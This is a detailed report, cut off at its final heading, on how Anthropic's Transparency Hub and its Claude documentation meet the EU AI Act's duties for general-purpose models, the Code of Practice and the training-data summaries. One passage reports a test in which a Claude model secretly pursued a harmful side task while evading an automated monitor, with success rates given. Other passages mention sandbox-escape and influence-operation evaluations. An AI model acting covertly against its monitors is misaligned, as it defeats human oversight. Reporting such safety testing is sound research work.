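# Anthropic's Transparency Hub and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models

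## What EU law asks of Anthropic and what signing the Code changed

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a set of public web pages describing the US company's Claude AI models, its voluntary commitments and its handling of misuse. The hub began as a voluntary project. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reports on what looks like its forerunner, a page with 72 promises that the company had made over 16 months. In the oldest archived version of the commitments page, dated 19 November, Anthropic (2024) listed eight frameworks behind such promises, including a G7 code of conduct and two sets of White House commitments. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, dates the launch post for the hub itself to 27 February 2025. The hub now has three main pages. The first has a summary table for each Claude model, which Anthropic (2026) last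 updated on 2 October. The second covers voluntary commitments, and the third covers misuse and enforcement. The third page also includes reports that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires Anthropic to produce.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The duties in that chapter apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Anthropic is Claude's provider. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

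### Four duties for every provider

Article 53(1) of the Act sets out four duties, which differ in who gets to see the result. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current wording.

| Duty | Who receives the document | Must it be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for downstream providers | Companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems | No |
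| Copyright policy | The Act names no recipient | No |
| Summary of the training content | Everyone | Yes |

The technical documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents. Anthropic must write this document and keep it current even if nobody asks for it, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. A provider established outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside the EU, who keeps a copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market. This appears to apply to Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. None of this is public, so an outside reader cannot tell from the hub or any other web page how complete Anthropic's technical documentation is.

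The second document is for downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into an AI system, such as a recruitment tool that runs on Claude. It must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own duties under the Act, and it must contain at least the items in a further annex. The model's provider may withhold trade secrets. The Act does not require a particular delivery method, so Anthropic could send the information to customers under contract or publish it. Public pages such as the hub's can serve as this document if they include everything the annex lists.

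Providers must have a copyright policy and follow it. EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis on which model training relies, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

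The training-data summary is therefore the only one of the four that the law itself requires Anthropic to publish. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Claude models do not qualify because Anthropic does not release their weights (the numerical values that training produces).

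### Extra duties for the most capable models

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, covers risks that are specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The harm may be to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

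Article 55 adds four duties for providers of such models:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave, and to document that testing
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures
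- to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack

None of the four requires publication. Only incident reporting has named recipients, the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. A separate article requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model qualifying, or of learning that it will qualify.

The usual trigger is the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these per second would take more than 300 years to reach that total. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, it may also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such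 as the model's number of users and access to tools. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

Strong indirect evidence suggests that Claude models fall under these rules, but outsiders cannot check the threshold directly because the hub's summaries of the current models give no figure for training compute. Anthropic (2026) describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, a public document first issued in December 2025, as the way it meets California's frontier AI law, SB 53, "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. These categories closely match the four risks that makers of systemic-risk models must assess under the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy,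 its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, is organised differently and has no threshold for manipulation.

The models' capabilities support the same conclusion. On the hub, Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to a person with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. It puts Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, in the same category. Anthropic would probably struggle to argue that its leading models are harmless exceptions. Its flagship models almost certainly carry the full set of duties, though the public evidence on compute is less conclusive for the smaller ones.

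### What the Code is and what a signature does

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and phrases such as "state of the art" leave a provider guessing at what would satisfy the regulator. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes three chapters:

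- Transparency, which contains the Model Documentation Form, a standard form for recording facts about a model
- Copyright, which sets out practical steps for the copyright policy
- Safety and Security, which matters only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk

The Code's first two chapters cover the duties in Article 53, and the third covers those in Article 55. The duty to publish a summary of training data is outside the Code because the AI Office issued the template for it separately. That duty applies to signatories and non-signatories on the same terms, so signing changed little about it for Anthropic.

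Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. A company that declines must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses case by case. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance would bring. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

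The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act grants a formal "presumption of conformity" to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical norm that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It grants no such presumption to providers that follow a code of practice, and it treats codes as a stopgap until a standard exists. A signatory that keeps its commitments has a good case that it complies, but the Commission could still find that it broke the law, and a signatory that ignores its commitments gains little from having signed.

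Anthropic's legal duties under the AI Act apply whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gave Anthropic and the AI Office a shared and much more detailed account of how to meet those duties. It also made Anthropic easier to hold to account, because outsiders can compare its conduct with specific written measures instead of a few lines of statute.

### Anthropic's decision to sign

On 21 July 2025, eleven days after the Code came out and twelve days before the duties took effect, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign because the Code advances "transparency, safety and accountability", values it said it had long championed. It also argued that flexible safety standards would let Europe benefit economically from AI, citing an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s.

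The most concrete reason for signing concerned safety frameworks. Anthropic had already called for rules requiring frontier developers to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks. The Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write such a framework, and Anthropic presented this as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Because Anthropic already had that policy, this part of the Code probably required less work from it than from a competitor starting from nothing. Competitors who signed would also have to do something similar.

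Anthropic supported the Code but wanted it to stay flexible. It pointed to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had revised several times in almost two years, most recently to clarify which attackers its security standard was meant to stop. It wrote that the industry was still working out how to assess the systemic risks in the Code, and that different risks call for different methods. It named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped to found, as a place where common practices could develop. Anthropic's case for flexibility is reasonable given how immature the science is, but it is also a request that companies keep a large say in what counts as good practice, and the two are difficult to separate.

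In the announcement, Anthropic wrote at some length about catastrophic risk but did not mention the duties that matter most for the hub, which cover copyright, training data and documentation for downstream providers. Its public reasons for signing the Code are, in effect, reasons for signing only the Safety and Security chapter.

The European Commission published a list of signatories on 1 August 2025 that included Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Since then, the list has shrunk from 28 companies in one copy of the Commission's page to 21 in a later copy, mostly because several small firms have dropped off. Anthropic appears in both copies.

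Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It must therefore prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendments left alone

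The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have legally bound Anthropic since 2 August 2025. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers took effect.

A third date, 2 August 2027, is the deadline for providers to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic announced in February 2025, is one of these older models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both released in September 2026, so the duties applied to them from the moment Anthropic placed them on the market.

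In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July. Headlines about delays to the Act refer mainly to this regulation and can mislead. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists long postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, but no delay for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows no change to the four duties in Article 53, the four in Article 55, the computing threshold or the three dates.

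The amendments did revise the provisions on how EU bodies assess codes of practice. They also extended the AI Office's supervision to certain AI systems that providers build on their own models, which may put Anthropic's Claude applications under the same supervisor as its models.

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to mark generated content in machine-readable form. It has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement. These duties are separate from the documentation duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a company could meet all of those and still break Article 50.

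## Comparing the hub's pages with the documents the EU requires

The Model Documentation Form, part of the Code's Transparency chapter, works well as a checklist for the hub. The Commission's page about the Code, as copied by the law firm Sidley, describes the form as a "user-friendly" way to record what the Act requires. The form groups its items under headings such as model properties, use, training process, data, computing resources and energy. Tick boxes next to each item show whether it goes to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, but there is no box for the public.

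A reader can make the comparison by looking for each of the form's items in the hub's report on one model. If an item is missing, it may be in the system card, Anthropic's long public report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, or failing that, in the documentation for developers who build on Claude. It also helps to check who is entitled to the item.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a good example because it is too recent for any transition period to apply. The hub gives its release date only as September 2026, while the launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), gives it as 28 September. A page in the developer documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, lists the model's limits as one million tokens (word fragments) of text at once and 128,000 tokens of output.

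The hub also links to a system card for Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's system cards tend to share a structure. The Claude Opus 5 card begins with short sections on training data and process, crowd workers and the usage policy. In the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and explains how it treats robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The Sonnet 5.5 card probably has a similar section.

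| Item on the form | Hub report on Sonnet 5.5 | Other public pages | Who must receive it under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and dates | Name and month of release | Exact date in the launch post | Authorities and downstream providers |
| Distribution and integration | Missing | Developer documentation | Authorities and downstream providers |
| Modalities | Text, voice dictation and images in; text and diagrams out | Size limits in the developer documentation | Authorities and downstream providers |
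| Architecture and size | Missing | No known public figure for size | Authorities and downstream providers |
| Acceptable use | Link to the Usage Policy | The policy itself | Authorities and downstream providers |
| Training process | Two general sentences | Probably a little more in the system card | Authorities |
| Data | Types of source and two cleaning methods | Probably crawler details in the system card; a separate training-data summary | Authorities and downstream providers |
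| Computing power | Missing | No known public figure | Authorities |
| Energy | Missing | No known public figure | Authorities |

Some of the hub's entries contain less than their labels suggest. The row called "Model architecture and training methodology" has nothing about architecture. Anthropic writes there only that it pretrained the model on large, diverse datasets and then trained it further to be a helpful assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's public statement of how Claude should behave. The hub also doesn't make clear whether Sonnet 5.5 was trained on users' data. In the entry on data, Anthropic writes that the model's training mix "may" include user data from feedback or bug reports, or data that users have explicitly allowed it to use. Its report on Opus 5.5 lists user data as part of the mix without the "may".

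### Why a gap on the hub is not a breach

Anthropic has to give the figures on computing power and energy to the authorities only when they ask, and it doesn't have to publish them.

Architecture and size are a harder case, because the Act's list of information for downstream providers includes the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model. Still, Anthropic could share the number with customers in confidence, and the Act allows the company to protect trade secrets. A business that builds on Claude and has received nothing about the model's size could reasonably ask Anthropic about it, but members of the public have no comparable right to the number.

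The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this documentation but doesn't require it. They must, however, publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request the documentation, and outsiders can check whether they have. The hub's commitments page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, lists addresses for reporting safety problems and security flaws but no contact for documentation requests. The Code doesn't specify where the contact details must appear, so Anthropic may well provide them elsewhere.

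Older reports on the hub cover more of the form. The July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 lists six ways to access the model, points to integration guidance and gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. It also names the cloud companies and software frameworks that Anthropic used in development. The five reports on models released in September and October have none of these rows.

This makes it unlikely that Anthropic relies on the hub to inform downstream providers. The Act requires it to tell those companies about distribution and integration, and if it used the hub to do so, it would hardly have removed both topics just after the Commission gained the power to fine it. The developer documentation and customer contracts are more plausible channels. The change still makes the hub less useful as a single reference.

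### Two documents called a model report

Most of the hub's report on Sonnet 5.5 covers safety results, which the Code addresses mainly in its Safety and Security chapter. A statement introducing that chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* page, lists Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the models with systemic risk that the chapter covers.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to the principle of continuously assessing and reducing systemic risks. In practice, they must write two kinds of document. The Safety and Security Framework is a company-wide plan for assessing risks and deciding which are acceptable. The Safety and Security Model Report applies that plan to a particular model.

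Anthropic also uses the name "Model Report" for the hub's summary tables, which are short public digests of the system cards and are not required by the Code. The Code's Model Report goes to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. In it, the signatory must justify why the model's risks are acceptable, say what would undermine that justification, and document its evaluations and safeguards.

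The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must outline the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place. Signatories may leave out details if publishing them would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as another that has already been through the full process.

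That exemption could matter for Sonnet 5.5. On the hub, Anthropic argues that the model stays below its higher risk thresholds largely by comparing it with Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests and did not reach those thresholds either. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. This argument resembles the reasoning behind the Code's exemption, but Anthropic does not mention the exemption on the hub.

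### How well the hub covers the Code's four risks

The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The hub's report on Sonnet 5.5 would cover these risks unevenly if it had to serve as the published summary.

The report is strongest on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives its conclusion, mentions the automated tests behind it and describes the filters meant to block dangerous requests. It also explains that Sonnet 5.5 has narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5 because it rates Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons. The report has no results for radiological or nuclear threats.

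The summary for Sonnet 5.5 also addresses loss of control. Anthropic says there is a low risk that the model causes catastrophic harm by acting in ways the company did not intend. In one test, the model tried to carry out a harmful side task in secret while doing an assigned job. It almost never succeeded when an automated monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5. The summary gives no percentages for this test, but the report on Claude Haiku 5.5 does for one such test. With reasoning hidden, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49% of the time.

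The Sonnet 5.5 report has no results on cyber offence. The omission matters because someone who read only the hub would not learn that Anthropic, in its launch post, rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as comparable to those of Opus 5, or that Sonnet 5.5 is therefore the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards like those on the company's most capable models.

Harmful manipulation is also missing from the hub. In the Code, it means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through a covert influence campaign. Some tests on the hub look related, but they are about how Claude treats the person it is talking to. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to see whether Sonnet 5.5 misleads its users, and the model did better than its predecessor on seven of eight behaviours. Anthropic also checked whether the model treats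 opposing political views alike.

Anthropic does test for something closer to that. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes an evaluation of how well a model can plan and run a simulated influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training scored higher than Opus 5 and slightly lower than Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with restricted access. A summary under the Code would need to describe this kind of result.

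The tests also vary between hub reports. Anthropic chose honesty and political balance for Sonnet 5.5, election integrity and safety as an agent for Haiku 5.5, and eating disorders and attempts to break out of a restricted computer environment for Opus 5.5. It calls these "select" summaries and refers readers to the system cards for the rest. The hub is therefore a poor tool for comparing models, and Anthropic may have run tests that the hub omits.

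Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the closest public match for the Code's Model Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, setting out possible routes to harm, the safeguards in place, the overall level of risk and its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. The Code requires much the same reasoning. Together, the Risk Reports and system cards probably come much closer to meeting the Code's publication rule than the hub's tables do.

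### From the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Frontier Compliance Framework

The hub's safety results follow the categories of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which helps explain the gaps. The Sonnet 5.5 report presents these results under the heading "RSP Evaluations". The policy currently sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for cyber offence or manipulation.

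When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, its Responsible Scaling Policy seemed likely to serve also as the safety framework that the Code requires. Five months later, the company separated its voluntary commitments from its legal ones. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". SB 53, the California act, has required frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks since 1 January 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

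The December 2025 post does not mention the EU, and its list of the risks the framework covers omits harmful manipulation. On the hub in July 2026, Anthropic describes the framework in almost the same words but includes harmful manipulation, which makes the list match the Code's four risks. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, names the same four in an example framework based mainly on the Code.

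The addition of manipulation is good evidence that Anthropic uses the framework for the EU as well as for California. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. Manipulation is not on that list, so SB 53 does not explain why Anthropic would include it, but the EU's Code does.

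This is only an inference, because Anthropic does not name the EU in its description of the framework on the hub, and "other regulatory requirements" could refer to several laws. The framework itself also may not have changed between December and July. The December post was about California, so Anthropic may have left out a subject that the state's law does not cover. Readers could check both points in the framework's own text, which Anthropic hosts outside the hub on its Trust Center, a site for compliance and security documents. At launch, visitors could read it there but could not easily download or copy it.

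Whatever its exact legal role, the Frontier Compliance Framework now shapes how Anthropic tests its models. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic writes that it assessed the model's risks as outlined in both this framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, issued on 1 September 2026, also cites both. The system cards are therefore more useful than the hub's summaries for comparing Anthropic's testing with the Code, because the summaries still follow only the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

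### The Code's absence from the list of commitments

The hub has a page for voluntary commitments, and the Code is voluntary to sign, so a reader might expect to find it there. On 28 August 2025, four weeks after the Commission named Anthropic as a signatory, Anthropic listed eight commitments:

- the G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI summit in Seoul
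- the Seoul AI Business Pledge
- the White House's voluntary commitments on safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- the Munich accord on AI and elections
- child-safety principles from the nonprofit Thorn
- the White House's commitments on image-based sexual abuse
- the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and extremist content online

The EU Code was not among them.

The Code still seems to be missing from the page as updated in July 2026. Anthropic labels most sections of the page with the commitments they relate to. Nine commitments appear in these labels, including two newer ones, the Trusted Tech Alliance and a set of commitments from New Delhi, but the Code does not. The full list can include commitments that appear in no label. In August 2025 it included the White House's commitments on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although no section was labelled with them. The Code could be on the current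 list in the same way, but nothing else on the page suggests it.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic regards the Code as a way to comply with the law rather than a pledge. Most of the listed commitments are promises that no regulator oversees, whereas the AI Office uses the Code to assess signatories. Anthropic's handling of its other legal duties fits this reading. The July 2026 page refers readers to the Trust Center for information on regulatory compliance. Anthropic writes in the section on marking AI-generated content that it is preparing to comply with "applicable laws" by their deadlines, but it doesn't name any.

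Anthropic does not apply this division strictly, because the hub also carries the templates that accompany Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which EU law requires. The company could just as easily publish a page on the AI Act there. It also justified signing the Code by appealing to its own values, much as a company would justify a voluntary pledge. It does not explain the omission on the commitments page.

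To find out which measures Anthropic agreed to follow by signing the Code, a reader needs the text of the Code rather than the hub.

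## Reading Anthropic's public training-data summaries

The hub has one short paragraph about training data for each Claude model. For recent models, most of the information is in the training-data summaries that Article 53 requires Anthropic to publish. The summary for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, is eight pages long.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses.

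The Commission wants the summaries to help people exercise their rights under EU law. Copyright holders are the most obvious users. The notice also lists people whose personal data a company may have trained on, businesses that want to check how diverse a model's training data is before they build on the model, and researchers. An AI developer might also learn that a rival trained a model on output from the developer's own model.

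The template is a three-part form. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, and ticks a size range for each kind of content, such as text or images. The ranges are very wide; the middle one for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The second part lists the data sources, and the third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The form applies to every stage of training, including fine-tuning after pretraining.

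To protect trade secrets, the Commission varies how much detail it requires by source. It requires the most about material that is already public, such as open datasets and websites, and very little about licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the contracts themselves. Providers never have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works they used.

### What Anthropic discloses about Claude Opus 5

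Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 reports the top range for both text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and images (more than one billion). It marks audio and video as not applicable. The latest data is from July 2026, when the model was released.

| Source | What the template requires | Anthropic's answer for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; general description of the rest | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; unnamed datasets on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face |
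| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences, and for what kinds of content | Yes, for text and images |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a description of the content and languages | Text and images from "diverse domains and content types" |
| Crawled websites | Crawler's name, behaviour and dates; description of the content; list of the top domains | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026; general types of site; no list |
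| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which products | Chats and coding sessions of users who send feedback or give permission; possibly staff use of internal models |
| Synthetic (AI-generated) data | Names of the models that produced it, if on the market; information about any others | Three types of model and some unreleased Anthropic models; no names |
| Other sources | A description in words | "acquired physical texts" |

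The hub's paragraph on Opus 5 is much less detailed than the summary. In it, Anthropic lists online information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data, along with two cleaning methods, deduplication and classification. Only the summary includes the rough scale of the data, the crawler's name and dates, the existence of licensing deals, and the physical texts. Those texts are presumably printed works that Anthropic scanned, since the template gives self-digitised media as an example for that field.

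The summary also names Anthropic Ireland, Limited, in Dublin as the provider and marks the field for an EU representative as not applicable. Anthropic therefore seems to consider Claude's provider established in the EU, and so not to need a representative.

### The weakest answers

The biggest gap concerns crawled websites. The template requires providers to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped, in the format "example.com", and allows them to supply the list as a downloadable file. Anthropic instead describes kinds of site, such as technical documentation, document-sharing sites and maths sites, and adds that the data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". These are only the endings of web addresses and don't identify any website.

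Anthropic's answer does not meet the requirement, as written, to list the top 10% of scraped domains. The form's instructions are specific, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells rightsholders that they will receive this list. In its defence, Anthropic could point to the Commission's notice, which describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", and to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, which reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule.

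Anthropic's answer on synthetic data is also weak. The template requires the name of any model on the market that generated training data, partly so that readers can see when one model was trained on another's output. Anthropic lists only "speech to text models", large language models and vision-language models, so readers cannot tell whether these were older Claude models or a competitor's. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so naming models is evidently possible. Like Anthropic, OpenAI lists no crawled domains.

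Anthropic names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no link or snapshot dates. It also used public image datasets but names none of them. The template counts a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data for any one kind of content. If no image dataset passed 3%, Anthropic must have used at least 34 of them. It is more likely that at least one was large enough to be named, unless Anthropic counts Common Crawl as its main public source of images.

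On copyright opt-outs, Anthropic says that ClaudeBot follows robots.txt "where appropriate" and respects paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs. It does not explain when following robots.txt would be inappropriate. Its answer covers only its own crawler, although the template's question also covers opt-outs in datasets obtained from third parties. A publisher that blocks ClaudeBot therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic used its pages through Common Crawl. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply robots.txt instructions for its crawler to public web datasets as well.

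Two other answers are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports no audio or video, but it used speech-to-text models to produce some of its synthetic data, which suggests that its training data includes transcripts of recordings. OpenAI ticks the boxes for audio and video and explains that transcripts partly represent them, so the two companies may have trained on similar material and classified it differently. The second answer concerns human feedback. The template gives data labelled by commissioned workers as an example of "other sources", but Anthropic lists only physical texts there, even though it mentions preference data elsewhere in the summary.

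Some short answers are adequate. On licensed data, Anthropic only answers "yes" and names two kinds of content, which is all the template requires.

### How researchers in Dublin grade the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades training-data summaries from many providers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which breaks the template into 242 questions that feed into two scores. The transparency score measures whether the required information is present, clear, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can find, understand and act on the information.

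According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the researchers gave each question a weight from 1 to 25, based on their own judgement of its importance. The Lab gives a C ("Marginal") to scores from 50% to just under 60%, and a D+ ("Inadequate") to scores in the 40s.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the summary 56.45% for transparency and 48.92% for usefulness, a C and a D+.

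| Part of the Opus 5 summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 85% | 76% |
| General information | 71% | 78% |
| Public datasets | 36% | 44% |
| Private datasets | 35% | 100% |
| Crawled websites | 65% | 24% |
| User data | 45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 51% | 41% |
| Data processing | 90% | 57% |

The data processing section scores highest for transparency, and the private datasets section scores lowest. The crawling section scores lowest for usefulness. The researchers found that Anthropic describes its crawler well enough but not the content the crawler collected, which probably explains the large gap between that section's two scores.

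Anthropic's other summaries have similar grades. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, seven of the eight graded Claude summaries have a C and a D+. The eighth, for Claude Haiku 5.5, has a slightly better C+ for transparency. The Lab is still evaluating Opus 5.5, and the tracker doesn't list Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic's large competitors have similar grades. Most of OpenAI's summaries have a C+ and a D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C, and Meta's models have the same grades as most of Claude's. The highest grades belong mainly to smaller developers, many of them open-source projects. Pleias, a small developer, has an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative has an A and an A+ for its Apertus model. A detailed summary is therefore feasible, though easier for a developer that relies on open datasets and has fewer commercial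 secrets to protect.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also praises Anthropic and Mistral for publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, which often reveal important differences, while Google covers broad families of models in one document. Unlike Mistral, Anthropic also names its crawler, and website owners need that name to block it.

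### What the grades can and cannot settle

The Lab describes low-quality summaries as "potentially in breach", but this is its researchers' reading of the Act and the notice. It does not bind the AI Office, and a low grade does not establish that Anthropic broke the law. Some low marks may also be due more to the template than to Anthropic. The Commission accepts very broad size ranges and deliberately requires little about private data, so a company could follow the template and still give readers few details.

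The researchers generally assume that a provider's answers are true unless the document contradicts itself, so a good score for correctness does not mean that anyone has checked the facts. How easy a summary is to find has the lowest possible weight in the grades, 1, although the Lab considers hard-to-find summaries one of the main problems in practice.

The objections about the crawled domains and the unnamed models behind the synthetic data do not depend on the scoring method, because anyone can compare Anthropic's answers with the template's instructions. The Lab's August post refers readers to a Euractiv article from the same day, *AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures*, for comments from providers and the AI Office.

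### Six Claude models without a known summary

The AI Accountability Lab's tracker lists six Claude models that, in the Lab's preliminary view, need a summary but don't seem to have one: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Lab's *Claude Opus 4.1* page gives the release date as 5 August 2025, three days after the duty took effect. The Claude summaries in the Lab's *Discovered Public Summaries* start with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

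Other large developers were also late. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from any leading AI developer. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the one-year delay before enforcement.

Anthropic may be able to justify the gap legally, depending on what counts as a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines for providers, further development after a large pretraining run is part of the same model's life cycle. If Anthropic made Opus 4.1 by training Opus 4 further, Opus 4.1 could count as a version of Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. Its summary might then not be due until August 2027, the deadline for older models.

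This argument is strongest for Opus 4.1 and harder to assess for the later models. It would cover a later model only if that model shares a pretraining run with one that was on the market before August 2025, which a new version number does not show. The Lab classifies Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 as new models but gives no technical evidence for this on its pages about them.

Anthropic's later practice weakens the argument somewhat. It published separate summaries for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so it does not skip the document just because the version number changed only slightly. It may have published them because those models came from a new pretraining run, or out of caution. The template's "model dependencies" field is where a provider must name any earlier model it modified, so the entries for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may show which explanation is right.

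Even if several versions count as one model, the provider must keep the model's summary up to date. The European Commission expects an update every six months when further training changes the summary's content, or sooner if the change is significant. Versions with identical summaries can share a document, but it must list each version it covers. The Opus 5 summary lists only Opus 5, so it cannot serve as the summary for the earlier models.

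It is also possible that some of the six summaries exist and the researchers missed them.

### Where Anthropic publishes the summaries

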